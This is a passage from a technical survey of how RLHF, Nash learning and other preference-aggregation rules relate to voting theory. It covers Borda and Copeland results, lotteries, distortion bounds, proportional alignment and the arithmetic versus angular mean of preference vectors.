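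Collapse can happen even when the Borda rule agrees with the majority. With two answers, a 60–40 split and a model that starts out giving each answer equally often, a tilt of 1 reproduces the split exactly, while a tilt of 10 makes the model give the majority's answer 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite work finding that strong optimisation amplifies majority views and makes a model's responses less varied. In the colour example, it instead amplifies red, the minority's favourite, because optimisation favours the answer with the highest score, which is red.

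The result also depends on the model's initial probabilities. If the model starts by saying blue 80% of the time and the other two colours 10% each, a tilt of 1 raises red from 10% to 14% and blue from 80% to 83%. Red grows by the larger factor because it has the higher Borda score, but most users would still get the answer "blue". At a tilt of 10, red becomes the most likely answer, at about 73%.

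The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows that it minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss. In place of the reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the original model's, multiplied by the weight of the drift penalty.

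Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose three standards for a faithful set of probabilities. Under the mildest, if some distribution reproduces every pairwise share, the method should return it. They prove that reward modelling meets this standard, if its distribution is taken to be the one a tilt of 1 gives from an even start. A distribution that reproduces every share exists only when a single set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit everybody's comparisons, so none exists for the five people. Under the second standard, the method should make answers equally likely if they hold equivalent places in people's rankings, as all three do when three equal groups form a cycle. Reward modelling meets this standard too.

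Their strictest standard covers every set of complete rankings. It divides people into groups so that each group's preferences fit a single scale, finds the matching distribution for each group, and averages these distributions, weighted by group size. For the five people, that gives blue 60% and red 40%, the same as a random dictatorship. Reward modelling fails this standard, and at a tilt of 1 it also gives green 11%, although green is nobody's favourite. Xiao and colleagues suggest a modified loss that aims at the right distribution, which they would estimate from the share of people who rank each answer first. That requires first choices from many people for each prompt, far more than most preference data contain.

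### Majority votes before training

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Xiao and colleagues prove that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule. The earlier proof still works, except that the share P(y beats z) is now either 0 or 1 because each pair has only one label. Averaging it over the alternatives therefore gives the fraction of head-to-head majority contests that y wins.

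With people who have complete and consistent rankings, this version of training has properties that the Borda version lacks. A Condorcet winner wins every contest, so it gets the top score. Unanimity also holds. If everyone prefers a to b, then a majority prefers a to anything that b beats, and a beats b as well, so a always has more wins. Among the five people, blue wins two contests, red one and green none. Extra phrasings of "red" no longer matter to blue, since it beats every one of them. (Near-copies can still tip the result when the majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.)

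The majority vote discards the margin, so blue's three-to-two win over red counts exactly as much as red's five-to-nothing win over green. Discarding margins also makes collapse worse. If all the labels agree with one ranking, widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scores fit best, and the gaps keep growing until the developers stop training or a penalty on large scores stops the growth. The language model is then trained as if a 60% majority were near-total agreement, and the two people who favour red have no influence on the order of red and blue.

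### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that developers usually buy only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. The recorded shares are then all 0 or 1 without any vote. They prove that ordinary reward modelling on such labels ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one, and recovers the whole majority ranking if the labels contain one. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite the Borda result.

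The theorem is right, but "majority" now has a different meaning, because each majority is one person. Suppose that for each pair of colours the developers ask one of the five people, chosen at random each time. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of them with probability 0.6.

| Labels collected | Chance | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| Red beats blue | 40% | Red |
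| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie |

So the real Condorcet winner comes first in barely a third of cases, and red comes first slightly more often. In the tie, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, and the scores are equal even though all five people prefer red to green. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that one-label training can break unanimity in this way. They also describe its agreement with majority rule as a largely incidental by-product of tight budgets, and recommend majority voting for developers who can afford several labels.

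If one person, chosen at random for each prompt, judges all three pairs instead, the fitted ranking is that person's, so blue comes first 60% of the time and red 40%. This rule is a random dictatorship.

The one-label theorem describes a reward model that memorises each prompt's labels, but useful reward models generalise across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts ask for the best colour in slightly different words, and each prompt has one label for each pair of colours. A model that treats these prompts alike must fit one set of scores to all of them. The thousand labels on red and blue then split about 40 to 60, the labels on the other pairs also split near their true shares, and the model recovers the Borda ranking.

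### Following a randomly drawn labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's welfare as picking one labeller at random for each question and following that labeller's choice. This conclusion looks incompatible with both of the others.

The colour example shows how this is compatible with the Borda result. Suppose the trained model has to choose between two colours, and picks each with its Bradley-Terry probability. Over one round of the three pairs, it picks red 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.4 times on average, blue 1.2 times and green 0.4 times. If a lottery instead draws one of the five people for each pair and picks the colour that person prefers, red gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 picks on average, blue 1.2 and green 0.4. The totals must agree because of the equation behind the Borda theorem. If each person's benefit depends only on which colour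 is picked, and not on the alternative, then each of the five does equally well on average under the model and the lottery.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for the case where answers are described by features and each person's benefit is a weighted sum of those features. If annotators also choose without random error, and each labels the same fraction of every kind of question, the lottery is a random dictatorship. An annotator's chance of being the dictator equals their share of the labels, so a developer who hires twice as many people from one country doubles that country's weight.

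Annotators therefore have nothing to gain by lying when the model picks answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, because a false label only shifts picks towards the answer the annotator likes less. This is surprising, since the Borda rule is open to manipulation. If the model instead always gives the top-scoring answer, a false label can change which answer is on top, so an annotator can again gain by pretending to prefer green to red.

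The equivalence holds only on average over all the questions. When the choice is between red and blue, the model picks red 58% of the time and the lottery picks it 40% of the time. The equivalence also fails if users ask a different mix of questions from the one in training, or if a strong tilt sharpens the model's choices. Sharpening can leave people better off than the lottery does. With two points for a favourite colour, one for a second choice and none for the last, the lottery gives the three people who favour blue 1.27 points per pair and the two who favour red 1.07. A model that always picks the higher-scoring colour gives everyone 1.33.

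These are the assumptions that separate the three results:

| | Borda | Copeland on the recorded labels | Random labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for each pair | Enough to reveal the population's shares | Exactly one, or one majority verdict | Pooled from everyone |
| Reward model | Any score for any answer | Any score for any answer | Weighted sum of features |
| What the proof describes | The order of the scores | The order of the scores | Each person's average benefit |
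| How the model answers | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Picks between two options with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Questions in use | One fixed prompt | One fixed prompt | Same mix as in training |

For a large reward model trained on many people's labels, the Borda description seems to fit the scores best. The random-labeller result then applies to behaviour only if the developers keep the tilt mild.

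### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

All the results about scores so far assume that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, so they cannot change one score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that this constraint alone can make a model rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

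Rawat works through a version with six answers and two features, which we can call length and politeness. Answer A has length 2 and politeness 1, answer B has length 1 and politeness 1, and answer C has 0 for both. Each has a near-copy that is shorter by 0.01, and C's copy, C′, is also more polite by 0.02. Sixty per cent of annotators value length and politeness equally. The other 40% want answers to be short and care about nothing else. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the first group because it gains more in politeness than it loses in length, and the second because it is shorter.

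Suppose a reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the scores that best fit those shares are evenly spaced, about 0.27 apart. A, B and C are also evenly spaced in length, so a weight of about 0.27 on length and roughly none on politeness fits almost perfectly. With those weights, C′ scores slightly below C because it is shorter. C′ over C is the only preference all annotators share, but the two have such similar features that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

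Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the effect to limits on the size of the weights. They show that if developers cap the total size, even a single annotator's preference can come out reversed. The best fit uses the limited weight on comparisons between very different answers, where it lowers the loss most, leaving little for comparisons between similar ones. When several annotators disagree, this can happen without an explicit cap. Every disputed pair adds to the loss whichever answer scores higher, and adds more as the scores move further apart, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

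*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that the reversal can happen under any loss in a broad family, including Bradley-Terry and the other standard losses, when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Majority voting on the labels guarantees unanimity with free scores, as the Copeland argument showed. But the paper proves that any rule that uses only majority verdicts and must return a weighted sum of features will sometimes violate unanimity.

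More data makes the problem worse. Rawat simulated the six answers with between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair, repeating each setting 30 times. As the number of comparisons increased, the share of Bradley-Terry fits that ranked C above C′ rose to 100%. With little data, the fit sometimes puts enough weight on politeness by chance to rank the pair correctly, but as data increases it converges to its true optimum, which ranks the pair incorrectly.

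The same simulation tested a fix from the paper that found the problem, a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule ranks answers from the top down. At each step it takes the remaining answer with the most majority wins, skipping any choice that would contradict a unanimous preference or that no set of feature weights could produce. It never reversed the unanimous preference, and with at least 100 comparisons per pair it also returned the majority's ranking every time.

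The repair made the method respect unanimity, but this affected only the order of two nearly identical answers at the bottom of the list. Both methods put A first, and A is the last choice of the 40% who want short answers, so that minority did equally badly under each.

### Richer models and better-chosen data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reward model more flexible than the two-feature one can still make this mistake. For polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, they construct answers and three annotators for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. The construction needs more answers as the degree rises, eight for quadratics and 22 for polynomials of degree four. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the weights. These proofs rely on carefully arranged cases, so they don't show how often a modern reward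 model, which learns its own features, reverses a preference that everyone shares.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell different answers apart, and the other from disagreements, such as cycles, that no single set of scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part, but they also expose cycles among answers the model previously could not tell apart.

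Dong and colleagues' smallest example is a three-answer cycle with two-thirds majorities. With one feature, the model cannot distinguish two of the answers, and all of the avoidable loss comes from this coarseness. With two features, it can distinguish all three, and all of the loss comes from the cycle. The best scores are equal in both cases, and so is the total loss. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best, and in their experiments it often was. But a perfectly fitted model with more features could always reproduce the scores of one with fewer, so its loss would never be higher. The advantage of intermediate models must come from how the models are fitted in practice. The example does show that better features cannot remove the loss from a real cycle when the model gives each answer a single score.

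Hollender and Kraiczy look for a solution in the data instead. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the standard loss respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. Then no unanimous preference can lie along a direction in which the answers vary too little to affect the fit. The guarantee also covers pairs that no annotator has seen, which matters because a reward model mostly scores new answers. Even with such data, the fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

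The voters can be a few written principles as well as people. If helpfulness and harmlessness are the two voters, reversing a unanimous preference means that the reward model prefers an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. Two principles will agree on a pair of answers far more often than a thousand annotators will, so a guarantee that the reward model respects unanimous preferences matters more when the voters are principles. To get that guarantee, developers would have to select or reweight their comparisons, since the pairs a language model generates are unlikely to differ evenly in every direction.

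## Proofs about rules that choose by lottery

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give to a prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore describe alignment as choosing a rule that turns people's preferences into a set of probabilities, then training the model to approximate those probabilities. Unlike an election for one office, a model that answers the same question thousands of times can give different answers in proportion to their support. If 40% of people favour red, it can say red 40% of the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it can treat the three answers alike instead of settling on one arbitrarily. Random dictatorship does both, while maximal lotteries do only the second.

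### Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship follows one person drawn by lottery, so nobody gains by lying to it. Your report matters only if you are drawn, and then you get whatever you reported, so you do best to report what you want. This argument works only if your chance of being drawn does not depend on your report, so Wojtowicz and colleagues require the designer to fix everyone's chances before any reports arrive. People do not need to know the chances.

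Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, the only strategyproof lottery rules that always follow a unanimous first choice are random dictatorships. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this result by restricting preferences. They assume, as in the previous section, that a person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and that the model chooses between two answers at a time.

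They then prove that a family of rules is strategyproof. For each question, the designer uses each person's reported weights to work out which of the two answers that person would choose, and counts it as their vote. The votes can be combined by any method in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and the model follows a unanimous vote. Majority voting on every question qualifies. So does picking each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which gives each person the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship. A person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits on the separate questions. A false vote can't make their preferred answer to that question more likely, and it brings no gain on the other questions. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because the rule uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

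Running the lottery literally would require storing a model for every participant and drawing one each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace them all. They summarise a model by its impact, meaning how far its choices favour each feature on average over all the questions. Everyone's benefit depends only on this impact, and each achievable impact, apart from those at the extremes, corresponds to exactly one set of feature weights. The designer can therefore average the participants' ideal impacts and solve for the weights that produce that average.

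Like the Bradley-Terry model in the previous section, the single model reproduces people's average benefits but not the lottery's answers. A developer who wants the answers to match people's views would have to run the lottery itself.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose one person in a group of 100 would gain 1,000 points from the first of two answers, while the other 99 would gain one point each from the second. Always giving the first answer produces 1,000 points. A random dictatorship gives it one time in a hundred and produces about 108 points on average, compared with about 550 for a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefit relative to a coin toss and prove that, whatever chances the designer fixes, some set of preferences leaves the lottery with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain. They add that this pattern,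 in which a few people care intensely and many care slightly the other way, did not generally arise in the four sets of recorded choices they tested.

Their proofs start from preferences that have already been estimated. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the step before that, where labellers can distort the noisy comparisons used to make the estimates. Their method, Median-of-MLEs, takes a median of fitted models (an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate), and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it as approximately strategyproof. A median makes sense here because it resists exaggeration better than an average.

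### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is based on majority margins instead of first choices. The margin of answer a over answer b is the share of people who prefer a minus the share who prefer b. In the corresponding game, two players each name an answer, and each earns the margin of their own answer over the other's. A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that does not lose on average against any other mix. Such a mix always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and linear programming can find one.

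When three equal groups form a cycle, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the maximal lottery chooses each answer a third of the time. The 23 voters from the first section form a less even cycle, in which A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B therefore gets 7/11, or 64%, A gets 27%, and C, the Borda winner, gets 9%.

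Under this formula, ranking an option higher can lower its probability. Suppose one of the two voters who rank the options C, B, A moves B to first place. B now beats C by 5 votes instead of 3, but B's probability falls from 64% to 54%. The probability of A, this voter's last choice, rises from 27% to 38%. Kim and colleagues list this kind of failure as a weakness of maximal lotteries. It also gives some voters a reason to lie, because a voter who really ranks the options B, C, A gets a better lottery by reporting C, B, A.

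If one answer beats every other, a player who names it can never lose, so the lottery gives it all the weight. Among the five people, blue beats both rivals by three to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery never picks the answer the other 49% prefer, and people who are in the minority on every prompt never get their preferred answer. A maximal lottery mixes answers when majorities conflict with each other, but disagreement among individuals is not enough. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count it in the rule's favour that a Condorcet winner is always chosen, since they regard such an answer as a consensus choice, though a 51% majority seems a weak consensus.

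Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same game to language models. Developers fit a model of how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, without giving the answers scores. They then train the language model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of an opponent, usually a version of the model itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of this training is the maximal lottery. The proof assumes that annotators who like two answers equally choose between them at random, so developers should shuffle the order of the answers. In practice, developers also add the usual penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, so the result only approximates the maximal lottery.

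### Distortion

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average benefit a rule can lose as a result. It assumes each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. A rule's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the rule delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means the rule always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average.

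Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, based on the benefit they get from each answer multiplied by a number η. Comparisons then reflect how strongly people feel, which they would not if everyone always chose the answer they liked better, however slightly. With η = 10, someone who gains 1 from one answer and nothing from the other picks the better one almost every time. If the gap is only 0.01, they pick it 52.5% of the time. People who barely care answer nearly at random, so their votes largely cancel out and the votes of those who care count for more.

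The cancelling is incomplete. For example, with η still at 10, 4.8% of people might gain 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer, while the rest gain 0.01 from every answer except a. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority leans very slightly against it, so every comparison between two answers splits evenly. Nobody who sees one comparison from each person can tell which answer is a, even though its average benefit is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other answer.

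Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about η/2 when η is large, if each person supplies one comparison and there are many answers. With several comparisons from each person, a clever rule might notice which choices go together. The bound then still covers every rule that gives little weight to an answer that loses all its majority contests, as both Borda and maximal lotteries do.

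Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. The proof needs one fact about the Bradley-Terry curve, which is that it lies between two straight lines. If U(x) is the average benefit from answer x, then

(share preferring x to y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y)),

where ℓ is a constant that depends on η. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any alternative, including the best one, so the left side is at least zero when x comes from the lottery and y from the best alternative. The best average benefit is then at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the bound above.

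The Borda rule has a weaker guarantee because a Borda winner only has to do well against the average of the pool, which may be poor. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later lowers the upper limit to about η and proves the same limit for the Copeland rule. With η = 10, maximal lotteries guarantee at least a fifth of the best possible average, while Borda and Copeland guarantee at least about a tenth.

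Random dictatorship does much worse. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of answers. Suppose each of a hundred people values a different answer at 1, the others' favourites at 0, and one compromise answer at 0.9. Random dictatorship always picks one person's favourite, so the average value is 0.01, while the compromise would have given 0.9. This matters more for language models than for elections, because open-ended questions have a great many possible answers.

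The drift penalty widens the gap between Nash learning and RLHF. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best model that drifts no further from the starting point, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, people mostly compare answers a and b with a popular third answer, c, and rarely compare a and b with each other. The majority gets a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Both answers usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of that minority, so the reward model scores it above a. If the pretrained model almost never produces c, the penalty keeps training from making c much more likely, and the trained model gives b instead of a, though b is useless to nearly everyone. The example requires the compared answers to differ greatly from the ones the model tends to give,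 and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when they match.

None of these bounds protects minorities, because distortion concerns only the average. If 51% of people want one answer, 49% want the other and all of them care equally, always giving the first answer produces the best possible average. Maximal lotteries, which have the lowest distortion available, always give the first answer in this case, so the 49% never get the answer they want.

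### Matching the population

A rule that gives the 49% their share has to aim directly at the population's proportions. With two answers this is easy, because one pair of scores can reproduce any split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the goal preference matching and pursues it by changing the last stage of training. Developers replace the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model with a bonus that depends on how likely the model is to give each answer. With Bradley-Terry scores, a bonus of −log(probability) works, because the model then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^(score). A 60–40 split produces a score gap of 0.41, so the model gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time.

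Three or more answers are harder, because people's comparisons may not fit one set of scores. The strictest standard of Xiao and colleagues therefore averages over groups whose comparisons do fit. They prove that people with complete rankings can always be divided into such groups, and that every such division gives the same distribution. The second claim is true if each group's whole rankings must fit the model, and the distribution then equals the shares of first choices, as in a random dictatorship. The claim can fail if only each group's pairwise shares must fit. For example, two people who rank the answers A, B, C and C, B, A split evenly on every pair. As one group, they give each answer a third. As two groups of one, they give A and C half each, and B nothing.

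Most preference data do not contain first choices. Suppose two people rank three options A, B, C and C, B, A, and two others rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. Each pair of people splits evenly on every comparison, but the first pair's favourites are A and C, while the second pair's are B and C. Any method that sees only pairwise shares must treat the two pairs alike, so it cannot reproduce a random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly chosen person. Kim and colleagues make the same point, and also prove that with M answers, no such method can guarantee every answer a probability greater than 2/M times the share of people who rank it first. With ten answers, that is a fifth of the share.

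Their own method, population-proportional alignment, works from the limits that the comparisons do reveal. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each of its rivals, so the answer's worst pairwise share, u, is the largest number of supporters it could have. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u:

probability of answer i = u(i) / (sum of all the u's)

For the five people, u is 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green, and the result is exactly proportional. For the 23 voters, u is 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C. These add up to 29/23, so the method overstates at least one answer's support. Every answer is still guaranteed at least 23/29, or about 79%, of its true share of first choices, and developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

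| Rule | Five people and three colours | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner every time | Red 100% | C 100% |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60%, red 40% | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% |
| Maximal lottery | Blue 100% | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |
| Population-proportional alignment | Blue 60%, red 40% | A 28%, B 38%, C 34% |

Adding copies of an answer can greatly raise its probability under this method. Suppose again that the pool holds four phrasings of "red" and that people are evenly split among them. Each phrasing's worst result is its loss to blue with 40% of the votes, so its u is 40%, the same as red's was before. Together, the four phrasings raise red's total probability to 73%, whereas a random dictatorship would still choose red 40% of the time. Here too, developers would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

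Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both respect proportions in this sense and always give a Condorcet winner, because giving one answer every time leaves no probability for the answers other people favour. As a compromise, they propose that developers multiply each u by e^(k·u) before dividing by the total. With k = 0 the result is proportional. With k = 10, the five people's model answers blue 92% of the time. As k grows, the method approaches a rule that always gives a Condorcet winner when there is one.

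The proportional version is not strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by lying. A group that shares a favourite and makes up a fraction w of the population can never push that favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so a 40% group can reach at most 70%. Borda and maximal lotteries have no such limit. However, the proportional method uses only people's favourites, so their second and last choices earn no proportional share.

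In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) keep more of each ranking by training several weighted reward models instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Two models are enough for the five people. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the colours as the three do, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks them as the two do. The majority ranking and the Borda ranking would each have some calibration error. The majority ranking, for example, treats two 60% preferences as certainties, which gives an average squared error of 0.107 over the three pairs.

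Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every share known. But Halpern and colleagues prove that developers need only around 1/ε models to bring the average squared error down to ε, however many annotators there are. Developers train the first model on the annotators' shares, then train each new one on the error the previous ones leave, readjusting the weights every time. They need several annotators for each pair, because a share cannot be determined from one label, but they do not need to know who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

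Because of anonymity, calibration on pairs does not recover anybody's actual views. If one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, a set containing the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B is perfectly calibrated, although one of its rankings puts B first and B is neither person's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that removing it would require richer questions, such as asking people to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

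### Answers that most people reject

If 1% of people love an answer and the other 99% find it appalling, a random dictatorship chooses it 1% of the time. People who object to lotteries usually have such cases in mind. A maximal lottery avoids the worst of these cases because it never chooses an answer that loses a majority vote against every alternative.

Developers can also limit the lottery by having the person drawn choose from a preset list of acceptable answers. People still gain nothing by lying as long as nobody's report affects the list, but whoever writes the list decides which minority views can be chosen. Halpern and colleagues offer a more mechanical filter, which removes any reward model that disagrees with annotators far more often than the best single model would. They prove that the remaining set stays roughly calibrated. But the filter does little where opinion is deeply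 divided. If even the best model disagrees with a random annotator on 20% of pairs, a filter set at five times that rate removes nothing, because no model can disagree on more than 100% of pairs.

The objection also leaves out how often a fixed answer disappoints people. Suppose users hold the same mix of views as the five people. Always saying blue gives 60% of users their favourite and 40% their last choice. Always saying red gives 40% their favourite and nobody their last choice. The random dictatorship gives 52% their favourite and 24% their last choice. Under this lottery, some users miss out on their favourite, but no large group always loses.

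The objection is much stronger when an unpopular answer is false or dangerous rather than just disliked. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than a calibrated one. They add that too many refusals make a model less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can still frame the question in a biased way.

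### Different answers to the same question

Under a lottery, two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers, and so may one person who asks twice. How often this happens depends on when the developer makes the draw. A single draw for the whole model gives everybody the same answers, but then either the 60% or the 40% gets its way on every question until the next model comes out. A draw for each user keeps the model consistent within one person's conversations but not between people. A new draw for each question spreads wins and losses most evenly, but it is the least consistent and can make the model give contradictory answers to linked questions. Drawing one complete reward model from a calibrated set avoids these contradictions.

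Developers can also avoid the draw. One use that Halpern and colleagues suggest for their set of models is to present several of the models' answers side by side in a single reply. Everyone who asks then gets the same reply, and minority views appear in it every time.

That works for questions of opinion but not when the model has to make a decision. One dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use concerns who should receive a donated kidney. If a new draw settled each case, two patients in identical circumstances could be treated differently because the lottery picked a different person's priorities. Consistency seems to matter more than proportionality here, and a developer who wanted a lottery would do better to draw once and apply the result to every patient.

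## Proofs about averages, proportional rules and protected minimums

A lottery shares influence by following different people's preferences on different draws. A developer who wants the same answer every time, as in the kidney example, has to merge everyone's preferences into one fixed way of scoring answers.

### Averaging and its defence

Suppose again that a person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and politeness. The person's weights form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Two people rank all answers the same way if their arrows point in the same direction, and in reverse order if their arrows point in opposite directions. Aggregating by arithmetic mean averages the arrows.

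This method became influential through the Moral Machine, a study in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating a vector for each participant and letting the car follow the average vector.

The best argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite to defend averaging. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and also the collective, chooses between risky prospects by expected utility, and that the collective is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then the collective's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities. The indifference assumption means that the collective utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person, and the collective,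 the average of their utilities for the two. So the function from that list to the collective utility must preserve averages, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does that. If each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of features, the collective's is too, and its weights are averages of theirs.

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get or how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Most of the proofs below set the length of every vector to 1, which treats everyone as caring equally. That is a decision about fairness, and we can't tell from comparisons alone whether it is correct.

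Some people also reject the assumption that a collective should follow expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that if a collective of Harsanyi's kind is indifferent about which of two patients gets a kidney, it must also be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to one of them outright. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### What averaging gives a minority

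Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does to two groups of unequal size, each with one shared vector. They assume that the differences between answers point in every direction equally often. Each vector then splits the possible differences into two halves, those it favours and those it doesn't, and two vectors disagree only in the wedges where their halves fail to overlap. So

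share of pairs on which two vectors agree = (180° − angle between them) / 180°.

Averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputed pairs, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. Their model implies these figures:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 26% | 37% |
| 150° | 13% | 26% |
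| 170° | 4% | 11% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

When two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel, and the remainder points in the majority's direction. A random dictatorship would give each minority exactly its 30% or 40% share at every angle.

The table assumes honest reports. Suppose the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population and their true vectors are 90° apart. If the majority tilts its reported vector 42° further away from the minority's, the parts of the two reports perpendicular to the majority's true vector cancel, and the average points exactly where the majority wants. The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report, so the outcome is stable and the majority wins every dispute.

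Feffer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true vector, so the average must equal that vector in any stable outcome. A stable outcome exists only when the angle between the groups is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is 138° for a 40% minority and 155° for a 30% one. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

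They argue informally that members of a group don't need to conspire, because each member wants what the group wants. But members need to know roughly how large the groups are and which way the average points. Paid annotators rarely know either, though participants in a public consultation might.

Replacing the average with a median is worse for the minority. Taking the median of each weight separately gives no individual a reason to lie, but with two groups it always returns the majority's weight vector, even when everybody is honest.

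### The angular mean

Under the formula for agreement, individual proportionality becomes a condition on angles. Baharav and colleagues divide each type's expected agreement by its share of the population, and score a rule by the lowest result:

lowest value, over all types i, of (expected share of pairs on which the ranking agrees with type i) / αᵢ

A score of at least 1 means that every type gets at least its proportional share in the long run. The arithmetic mean has a worst-case score of zero, whatever the mix of answers. If a majority and a minority are exactly opposed, the average points in the same direction as the majority's vector, so the minority's preference never prevails on any pair.

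The proposed replacement is the angular mean. Both means choose the vector that keeps a weighted total of squared distances as small as possible, but they measure distance differently:

- The arithmetic mean, rescaled to length 1, minimises the sum of αᵢ × (straight-line distance to type i)².
- The angular mean minimises the sum of αᵢ × (angle to type i)².

A small concession to someone on the opposite side, such as moving from 180° to 170° away from them, cuts the squared straight-line distance by less than 1% but the squared angle by 11%. The angular mean therefore gives more weight to small concessions to people who disagree strongly with the rest.

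Suppose 60% of people want long answers and don't care about politeness, while the other 40% want short answers and care slightly about politeness, and the two groups' preference vectors are 170° apart. The arithmetic mean lies 19° from the majority's vector and 151° from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs and with the minority on 16%. The angular mean lies 40% of the way along the arc from the majority to the minority, 68° from the majority and 102° from the minority, so it agrees with them on 62% and 43% of pairs. On the pairs where the groups disagree, the angular mean agrees with the majority exactly 60% of the time and with the minority 40%, which matches their shares of the population.

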